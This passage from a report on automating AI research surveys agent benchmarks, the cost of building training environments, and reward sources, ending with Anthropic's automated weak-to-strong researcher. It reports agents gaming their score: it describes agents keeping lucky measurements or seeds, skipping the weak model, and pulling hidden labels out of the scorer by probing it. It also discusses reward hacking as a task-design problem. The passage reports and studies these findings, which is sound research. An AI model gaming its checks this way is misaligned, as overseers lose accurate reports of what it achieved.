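| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, and by the end it had closed ten times as much. The 24-hour comparison is fairer, though it still uses each model's best run. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, picked the best after a day and let it continue if it looked promising. The scaffold also affected scores. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with Prime Intellect's scaffold and 46% with the one made by Kimi K3's developer.

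NanoGPT-Bench and Prime Intellect's test have different rules, so the rise from 9% in May to 82% in August doesn't measure a rate of improvement. Still, the large differences within Prime Intellect's experiment make it unlikely that the May result describes the newest models. These models started from a program that was already tuned, so adjusting settings could not have improved it much. They changed the optimizer, but none of them invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

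Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models mainly to how they ran experiments, since almost all of them found the same good ideas. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash caused by their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed old changes that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. These are elements of research judgment, but the agents had a reliable score after every experiment.

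METR's note on cost describes a harder version of the task, in which agents tried to improve on nearly the latest human work. METR started six long runs from the 78th speedrun record, which took about 86 seconds. To compare the agents with people, it used an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. Two leading contributors' estimates of their own working time implied that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, so even the best agent achieved a speedup of only roughly 1%.

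Best scores also need checking. In two of METR's six runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the starting program. Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that keeps the fastest of many measurements will record improvements that don't exist. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR thinks the speedrun's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

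The 82% and the 1% measure different things. In Prime Intellect's test, people had already shown that a much better program was possible, and the useful techniques were in published papers that the models may have seen in training. In METR's test, people had already made the improvements that were easy to find. METR did not test Fable 5 or Opus 5, so better models may also explain part of the difference.

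### How long agents keep improving

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how agents improve during a long task. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are scientific or machine-learning problems, and the rest include software engineering, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and some continued for up to 72 hours. The agents could test their work locally and submit it to a separate grader for feedback.

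Individual runs were irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all tasks, however, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the agent would ever reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score at 12 hours to within about one point.

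The ByteDance researchers also estimate that, among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning has doubled about every three months. Scores would rise much more slowly. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 60 points, gets halfway there in 8 hours and has a $\beta$ of 1. After 12 hours it scores 36. A new model with the same ceiling and $\beta$ that learns twice as fast, getting halfway in 4 hours, scores 45 after 12 hours, which is only a quarter higher. The estimate covers less than a year of models, and the models in the main experiment used different scaffolds and amounts of memory.

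Agents seem to have become better at using long periods. In RE-Bench, agents from 2024 lost their lead over people within eight hours. GPT-5's progress on ResearchGym typically stopped after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 produced no better results. It spent the extra time on retries and debugging, and in one run an agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that the job had stalled. Fable 5, by contrast, made half of its progress on the speedrun after the first day. These tests differ in tasks and computing budgets, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the models. But on EdgeBench, agents that kept working from their accumulated experience also did better than agents that started over several times.

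### Tests that require a new method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate inventing a method from tuning one. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent may change only one component of a system, such as its optimizer or its training objective. The agent can't enlarge the model beyond a limit or change the shared training settings. It sees the full code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method has to work in at least three settings. One pass through all the tasks takes about 705 hours on an H100.

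On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The researchers combine scores across settings using a geometric mean, which penalizes methods that work only in some settings. A method that scores 0.6 in two settings and 0.1 in a third gets 0.33, while an ordinary average would give it 0.43.

Lyu and colleagues tested five models on all the tasks and ten more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 30 of the tasks. They concluded that the agents were far from reliably beating the human methods and were better at tuning than at invention. Giving the agents more computing time, more attempts or more background information did not by itself solve the problem. Human experts who examined the agents' methods rarely found a new mechanism, and when they did, the agents had often justified it poorly.

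Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares agents with one recent human discovery that they have not seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the comparison uses only one discovery, the result is weak evidence of how agents would do on an average research project.

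Agents beat published results more often in other sciences. NatureBench has 90 tasks based on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. *NatureBench and the Discovery Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 beat the published result on 16 tasks (17.8%) and GPT-5.5 on 13. A difference of three tasks is too small to rank the two models.

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, also withholds the score while the agent works. Each agent receives one of 25 open research problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a model. It has 12 hours and access to H100s, and it must devise its own way to measure progress because it can't see how the final evaluation works. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that none of the five models tested reached the target on any problem.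 Claude Fable 5.2, a more recent model than the one that closed 82% of the gap in the speedrun, came first with an average score of 0.523.

### How the choice of tasks affects the results

Researchers build benchmarks from work they can score, which excludes much of research. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and used a language model to filter out theory, analysis and surveys, papers without public code or data, and experiments too large for one modest graphics chip. This left 90 papers, from which they chose five. These filters excluded work that takes a lot of computing to check, or that explains a result without improving a number.

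METR has similar requirements for the problems it uses to compare the costs of people and agents: progress should be regular, cheap to verify and measurable by a single number. METR warns that each requirement makes the problem simpler than real AI research and could make agents look more useful than they are. In MLS-Bench, an agent can change only the parts of each system needed to reproduce established methods, so it cannot make a discovery that requires changing other parts.

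Designers also choose tasks with current models in mind. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that benchmarks are often calibrated to show progress over past models, and that developers sometimes train for them. A test on which every model scores zero is little use for comparing them, so designers tend to include tasks that some model can almost do. Scores then start on the steep part of the logistic curve, which partly explains why they rise quickly.

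Other designers choose tasks because models fail them. The ByteDance team, for example, looked for problems that no current agent could saturate. This makes scores low at release and leaves them room to rise, but it doesn't indicate how fast they will rise. The team also required that agents be able to improve with feedback during a run, which favors tasks on which longer runs score better.

Training on the benchmark is harder to detect. According to METR, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether it trains models on the speedrun. Prime Intellect's experiment banned internet access, which stopped agents from looking up the records but couldn't remove anything they had already learned. Rapid progress on a famous public problem is therefore weaker evidence of general research ability than the same progress on a problem developers have never seen.

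### What the fast-rising scores have in common

The clearest example of a fast rise across model releases is Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks taken from scientists' own work. At its release in August 2026, Terminal-Bench reported that Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in most fields. None of these three models scores above 40% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scores 68%, and Opus 5.5, released later that month, scores 63%. The best score rose by at least 28 points within about a month, far more than the margin of error of three or four points. The designers plan to retire tasks that agents saturate, so tracking the rise will require comparing scores on the same version.

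Each Terminal-Bench-Science task is a workflow that a scientist has specified and an evaluator can mark as completed or not. In the speedrun, the goal is a number that a program measures in minutes, and people have shown that large improvements are possible. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, is similar. Lyu and colleagues classify it as not requiring a new method, and it compares the agents' assistants with those that developers have already produced.

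A clear score alone doesn't make a task easy. In ResearchGym, agents could check their score at any time, but GPT-5 still failed to beat the baseline in 14 of 15 runs. It also failed when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it the main idea of the missing method, which suggests that it had more trouble carrying out ideas than choosing them. But it also explored few ideas. More than 20 runs on the task of learning without forgetting all produced variations of the same approach. Newer models ran experiments carefully in the speedrun, so they are probably somewhat better at carrying out ideas. There is less evidence that they explore a wider range of ideas, since even the best speedrun programs combined familiar techniques.

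The low scores on MLS-Bench, InnovationEval and FrontierML could still rise quickly. In the speedrun, some models closed less than a tenth of the gap, and not long afterwards others closed most of it. Someone who had seen only the early results might have predicted a long plateau. FrontierML would be the most informative of the three to repeat with later models, because its agents have to judge their own progress without a visible score. If its scores rise as fast as those in the speedrun, that obstacle is smaller than the current results suggest.

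## Whether new training tasks can be made fast enough

Models can now write and check simple computer tasks for about a dollar each, so developers are unlikely to run out of them. Good research tasks are harder to supply, because there is less finished research to copy them from and each attempt at one takes longer. Leading developers publish little about their training tasks, so outsiders have to judge the supply from prices, vendors' revenue and academic experiments.

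### Why tasks wear out

When training works by comparing a model's attempts, a task is useful only while those attempts earn different rewards. Suppose the reward is simply pass or fail, and the model passes with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed results in 8 attempts | Chance in 64 attempts |
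|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 99%, a developer using groups of eight attempts would need about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group that the model can learn from. Larger groups keep an easy task useful for longer, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much computing as a group of eight. Developers who drop a task at a pass rate of 70% stop using it long before it becomes useless, presumably because they expect harder tasks to make better use of the same computing time.

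A task therefore becomes less useful for training as models improve, much as a benchmark becomes less useful for measurement. In the earlier logistic curve example, three equal gains in ability raised a model's score from 50% to 95%. For a training task, the same gains would cut the share of useful groups of eight from 99% to 34%.

Tasks with a graded reward can stay useful for training longer than pass/fail tasks. If the reward in a speedrun depends on the training time, two successful attempts can still earn different rewards, and the model can keep learning until it gets close to the best possible time or the differences become too small to measure. Many measurable research problems have this advantage over bug fixes, which either work or don't.

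### How an environment is made

Someone making an environment has to choose the work, build the tools and data, write the scorer, check for shortcuts and set the difficulty. Bug-fixing environments are the best documented. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the makers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, automated much of this. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

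SWE-rebench started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 30,000 software projects. It kept those that fixed a clearly described problem, had been accepted into the project, and included tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing the software. The project's own tests score each task. At least one test had to fail before the human fix, and after the fix all the failing tests had to pass without any others breaking. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

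Kourabi and Patel expect that leading developers automate the process in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train DeepSeek V3.2.

Checking for shortcuts takes longer, because a scorer that looks sound often fails once a capable model has trained against it. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a task resistant to reward hacking takes "many many iterations." Developers can set the difficulty by running the current model on each task many times. A task that the model never solves might be hard or impossible, so some vendors ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. Developers may still want a few tasks that the model always fails, since these can become learnable after it has trained on easier ones.

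Training tasks for other kinds of office work take more effort to build. To train a model to book accommodation, a vendor might build a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, ask the model for the cheapest two-bedroom apartment on certain dates, and check its answer. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one. But a researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors have an AI model produce the copy quickly, and that the resulting website is too buggy to use for training.

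### Experts and the firms that hire them

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex programming tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

A large industry has grown up to supply this work. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Other firms recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers to design tasks and write rubrics. Mercor has the largest publicly reported figures. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on the year before, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.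 About 91% of this revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. The six largest Chinese developers spend an estimated $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Both this estimate and Mercor's figures include other training data and model evaluation as well as environments.

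Developers spend far more on computing than on training environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI's computing bill for research and development in 2026 was projected at about $19 billion. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. He takes this as a sign that computing drives progress more than data does. Dwarkesh Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

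The 20-to-1 ratio of computing to data spending suggests that developers are not short of money for tasks. A company could double its data budget by moving 5% of its computing budget to data. Companies that do not do this may think that extra tasks add little, or they may be unable to buy more at the quality they need. One founder's experience supports the second explanation, because the main limit on sales was the difficulty of making more tasks that were good enough.

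People who can make good tasks also seem to be scarce. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Google was in talks with Mechanize, which builds programming environments, over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. That is over $40 million per employee, although Google may have wanted more than tasks from the deal.

Mechanize's founders had argued a year earlier, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), that developers should buy fewer and better tasks. In their example, a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on each one. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs, so saving a few hundred dollars by buying a badly made task isn't worthwhile. The founders predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand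 dollars per task within about a year. They had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their reasoning also explains why many cheap tasks might not help much.

### Tasks written by models

Automated systems can produce tasks for much less money. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes one that writes tasks for agents operating ordinary computer programs and scientific software. It drafts three candidates at a time, checks them against fixed rules, has a language model review them, and runs them in a container. An accepted task takes under four minutes to produce and costs between $0.93 and $1.01, several hundred times less than most human-made tasks. The tasks' scoring programs run successfully 94.5% of the time, but that rate falls by about a third without the reviewing model. The rate doesn't measure how many tasks are good, because a scoring program can run without errors and still give the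 wrong score.

Many systems divide the job of making a task among several agents. In one example from the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks" into tasks with their own files and scoring rules. It rejects contradictions, such as a safety rule that forbids an action the scorer requires, and discards a task if repeated attempts to generate it fail.

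Careful checking matters because models make many faulty environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked websites generated by a language model. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed broken steps in the middle of a workflow. Training on the unchecked websites worked poorly because the model often failed when the website was broken. Training on verified websites produced better results on new ones.

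A rough calculation shows how checking affects the cost. Let $c$ be the price of making a task, $k$ the cost of the computing used to train on it, and $u$ the share of tasks that work. If the developer discovers the faults only after training, each working task costs

$$\frac{c+k}{u}$$

The table uses Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for computing costs. It assumes that 90% of the tasks humans make and check will work, and that all working tasks are equally useful.

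| Source of tasks | Price per task | Share that work | Total cost per working task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1,000 | 90% | $3,780 |
| Model, unchecked | $1 | 49% | $4,900 |
| Model, checked | $1 | 90% | $2,670 |

The unchecked tasks cost the most overall, even though they are almost free to make. In practice, a developer could drop a task after one group of attempts if they all failed, so impossible tasks waste less than this. Tasks that reward wrong answers are more dangerous, because their mixed results make them look useful.

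Models also struggle to write tasks that are difficult for models. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model writes a task in one go, another model of similar ability can often solve it, however complicated the wording. AutoGym therefore plans the solution first and builds the task around it. The plan supplies the correct result, and the designers can add steps or distractions. Other systems also work backwards from a solution. SWE-smith plants bugs in working software and keeps those that make at least one test fail, and CLI-Gym has agents break a working computer system that another agent must then repair. This lets a model create problems that it might be unable to solve, but someone or something must first have produced the working version.

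*Envs-FORGE* (2026) adjusts the difficulty of tasks to the model being trained. It estimates how often the model passes an existing task, then rewrites the task to bring it closer to the limit of the model's ability. After training on these tasks, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 solved 49.2% of one set of command-line tasks on the first try, up from 40.0%, and 29.4% of another set, up from 23.0%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include the benefit of practice as well as of adjusting the difficulty. Each method in the experiment used fewer than three million tokens to produce 100 environments.

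The new systems have also changed Greenblatt's view. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected AI models to struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, but by August 2026 considered them pretty good at it when given an idea of what to build. Greenblatt now attributes most of the improvement in environments since 2024 to AI labor and better knowledge of which environments to make, rather than to hiring more experts.

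### Research tasks are harder to mass-produce

Turning existing work into tasks yields far fewer research tasks than programming tasks. ResearchGym considered 1,387 papers and found only 90 suitable. That is about 6%, similar to the yield from pull requests, but there were more than 300 times as many pull requests to start from. Each attempt at a ResearchGym task also takes up to 12 hours on a GPU, so a group of 64 attempts would need up to 768 GPU-hours. The cost of computing could therefore limit training even if good tasks were plentiful.

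Developers can invent research tasks instead. Greenblatt suggests asking a model to train small language, image or video models as efficiently as possible, and rewarding it based on the result. A developer could also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it. These tasks resemble parts of AI research and can be scored. Greenblatt expects decisions about very large experiments to be the hardest to practice, since even human researchers get only a few tries at them.

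Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that AI companies have an advantage in making new training tasks because they do AI research themselves. They can see where their models fail and build tasks around those failures. A company that wanted to automate biology or law would first need access to other people's work.

Forethought, a research organization, nevertheless expects the supply of training tasks to become harder to expand as models approach the best human researchers. Until then, developers can copy what experts know and what engineers have built. After that, models will have to create tasks and demonstrations that are better than anything available to copy. Forethought thinks this would slow progress without stopping it, because people can often pose a hard problem and check an answer even when they can't solve it. It also notes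 that training data in many areas is already close to human expert level. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect may be small.

### How much progress has come from better data

People who measure AI progress often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all gains that don't come from more computing. Epoch AI calls the term a bit of a misnomer, since the gains can also come from better data. Beren Millidge went further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge observed that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, had almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performed far better. Millidge attributed this almost entirely to Qwen3's larger training data, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

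Millidge offered no detailed evidence but proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. Dwarkesh Patel and a student, Jerry Han, later ran a similar experiment, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in 2026. They combined publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Replacing the oldest text with the newest cut the computing needed to reach the same test score by a factor of 12, while replacing the oldest methods with the newest cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

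The experiment used at most $10^{19}$ calculations to train each model, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Some improvements in methods matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, so a small experiment understates their value. Larger models may also benefit less from carefully selected text. The experiment tested the initial training on text, not reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

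"Data progress" also covers both filtering existing text and paying experts to write new material. The newer text collections are better mainly because researchers learned how to filter web pages, which required no paid expert writing. Greenblatt regards this filtering as ordinary research that automated researchers could speed up by testing different selections of text. Patel and Han's result therefore supports the claim that data matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that progress depends on a growing supply of human-made tasks.

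### Patel's objection to building in one skill at a time

Millidge compared producing expert data and environments to building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. Millidge took the need for so much specialized material as a sign that models still lacked a basic ability to learn.

Dwarkesh Patel developed this into a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in training them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. People don't need to practice on every piece of software they might use, and Patel took the companies' spending on such training as a sign that they expected their models to generalize poorly.

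Patel gave the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said that training a model for this would be easy, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. Building a training environment for each variation and each new task would cost more than it was worth. The same objection applies to open-ended research, where many tasks arise only once.

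One reply is that training a common skill into a model once can be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and command-line tools, but thought most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company or project.

Another reply is to treat the whole production process as the learner. A reader commenting on Patel's essay imagines a large group of AI agents that notices it lacks a skill, builds environments for practicing it, trains on them and updates its models. The group might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting experience, it could still learn the skill sooner. On this view, progress that comes from better data still counts as progress, even if it is inefficient. The reply depends on the group being able to practice easily and repeatedly, and the reader concedes that nobody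 could learn to win a war this way.

The reply is more convincing for AI research than for the economy as a whole, because AI research requires fewer skills and many of them have measurable results. Patel's own view has moved in this direction. In November 2026, Patel still maintained that models' missing learning abilities make them less productive at work, but no longer thought this would prevent them from automating AI research, and forecast that the automation would be rapid.

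### Does practice in one environment help in another?

Developers need fewer training environments when skills transfer better between them. A model that had to practice every research activity separately would need environments covering nearly all of them, but a much smaller collection could be enough if practice on some activities improved performance on many others.

The experiments on generated tasks suggest that training transfers to similar tasks. Training on verified synthetic websites helped with websites the model had not seen, and training on 100 command-line environments improved results on separate command-line benchmarks. These findings provide little evidence on whether practice at fixing software would improve a less similar skill, such as designing experiments.

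Opinions differ on how well reinforcement learning generalizes to tasks that are less like the training tasks. Forethought thinks this generalization is still fairly limited, and that developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research. One of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. In the September 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Millidge said that some generalization from reinforcement learning was already visible in practice.

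Greenblatt expects good but not perfect transfer within AI research. Models are already useful for work that differs a lot from their training environments. Developers could also train models to learn, by building many environments in which a model has to understand an unfamiliar situation and adapt to feedback. A strong test of transfer would be to leave a whole type of research task out of training and see whether models get better at it as they practice other types more. Companies could run this test now, but outsiders can't, because they don't know what the models have practiced.

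### Signs that the supply is failing

A useful measure of whether training tasks are in short supply is the cost of raising a model's score by a fixed amount on environments it has never practiced in. If that cost rose faster than developers' budgets, and cheaper automated tasks didn't bring it down, supply would be falling behind. A rising price per task would not be enough to show a shortage, because developers might pay twice as much for a task that covers a week of work instead of a day and get better value from it.

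Falling gains per task would be an earlier warning. A developer could train copies of the same model on 100, 200 and 400 tasks from one source, using the same amount of compute, and compare the results. If the extra tasks barely helped, that source would be nearly exhausted, though another might still work. Greenblatt thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would not have made a huge difference to AI research. If so, hiring more experts may already add little, and continued progress depends more on automated tasks.

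Faulty scorers are harder to track, because they cause a larger share of failures as models improve, even when their number stays the same. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are impossible to pass because their scorers are faulty. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 525 tasks, and about one in ten of those failures is due to a faulty scorer. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 98, and about half of those failures are due to a faulty scorer.

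To find out whether task quality is declining, a developer should have people inspect a random sample of each new batch. The sample should include tasks that the model passes, because inspecting only failed tasks would miss scorers that reward bad work. If the share of faulty tasks rose as tasks became longer and harder, producing more of them would not fix the shortage.

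## Whether research results can be turned into a training reward

When a program can score every attempt, AI agents can already work on a research problem for days and beat human researchers. In one experiment at Anthropic, agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak model's performance and the best a stronger model could achieve, while people closed 23%. Developers have also started to reward work that no program can score, using AI graders and citation counts, but these rewards match expert judgment only loosely. Choosing what to work on is the hardest thing to reward, because it may take months or years to find out whether the choice was good.

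### Search and training

In a search loop, agents use a score to improve a solution, such as a proof or a piece of code, while the model behind the agents stays the same. In a training loop, the developer uses scores to change the model so that it does better on other problems too.

Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in the NanoGPT speedrun by searching for a better training program. The search did not change Fable 5 itself, so the model would have brought no extra skill to the next problem. This is easy to miss in AI research, where the solution is often a way of training models. In this run, Fable 5 repeatedly trained small language models, but was not trained itself.

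Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, note that many recent systems for automated research depend on search. Some of these systems combine search with training by adjusting the model while it works on a single problem. Developers can also use search to improve the next model, by training it on records of earlier searches or by adopting a better training method that a search has found. But these steps take time, so fast progress in search doesn't mean that models are improving at the same speed.

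Training demands much more of a reward than search does, because the reward has to score every attempt, including the failures. A search needs only one good solution, which people can inspect before they use it. When Falck and colleagues trained a model to replicate published research, they made more than 400 adjustments to the model and used 80 attempts for each, or over 32,000 attempts in total. They paid experts £150 to rank up to six attempts at a task, so having experts rank them all would have cost at least £800,000.

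### Four sources of reward

The table orders research work by how directly a developer can get a reward from it.

| Research work | Source of the reward | Delay | Main cost | How the reward can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program checks every step | Seconds to hours | Computing | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| An experiment with a measured result | A program calculates a score | Minutes to days | Running the experiment | The method may exploit the test, or fail elsewhere |
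| A report or replication | A model or person grades it against a rubric | Minutes to hours | Model use or expert time | The grader may have poor judgment |
| A choice of direction | Later results, citations or adoption | Months to years | Doing the research and waiting | Luck and popularity affect the outcome |

One research project can involve several kinds of work. Someone who develops a new training method has to choose a direction, run experiments and explain the results. An AI developer could easily reward the experiments and still have no good reward for the choice of direction.

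### Mathematics as a closed loop

Mathematics has the most reliable reward. A person or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The check requires only computing time and gives the same result every time.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Human referees would have needed years to read it, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day.

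The checkers had to answer four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it rely on a bug in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. That comparison is a small job and is needed only once per problem, after which a program can score any number of attempts.

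Mistakes in a theorem's statement matter more when a developer trains a model on many thousands of theorems. If another model makes errors translating them into Lean, the model in training could be rewarded for proving something easier than the original theorem. Developers also need theorems that the model can sometimes prove, whereas a search can divide a hard problem into smaller results that Lean checks one at a time.

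Even when results can be checked automatically and used as a training reward, people can still have important work to do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The project took months, and although an automatic check replaced the referee, a mathematician still chose where to look. Other results needed less guidance. According to Torres, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

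AI research results can be checked, as mathematical proofs can, when the research has a measurable target such as a model's loss. AI research also has an advantage, because an experiment can show that one method is slightly better than another, whereas a proof either passes or fails. A company can use a training method that nobody understands, just as mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has yet read in full.

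But an experiment establishes less than a proof. A theorem holds in every case it covers, while a training method that works on one dataset with one small model may fail with others. Repeating an experiment also takes more resources than rechecking a proof, and the results vary by chance. Lean's checker is very hard to fool, but datasets often contain shortcuts their designers haven't noticed.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

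The best test of a closed loop in AI research is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. In the main task, each example contains two chat responses, and the label marks one as better. The strong model has to learn from these labels without copying the weak model's mistakes. The researchers used small models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so that each training run took less than two hours.

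They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and $a$ is its accuracy with the new method, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a-w}{s-w}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

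Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a different broad starting direction but did not tell it how to organize its work.

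In this search loop, the agents trained the small models many times, but Claude Opus 4.6 itself did not change. Wen and colleagues suggest training future research agents on the agents' logs, since the logs include the failed ideas that researchers usually leave out of papers.

The comparison with people somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they learned a lot about that test from hundreds of scores, even though its labels were hidden. Still, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, and some of the agents' methods worked on data they had not used during the search.

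The researchers tried two of the methods on separate tasks: judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The researchers chose a method with a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, trains the strong model on corrected labels, and then uses that model to improve the estimates. The method raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's existing knowledge, and that a different way of questioning it might have helped. They also say that the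 agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

The agents also gamed the score in several ways:

- On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without using the weak model.
- On the coding task, they wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and whether that model tended to be right.
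- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted hidden labels from the scoring program by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

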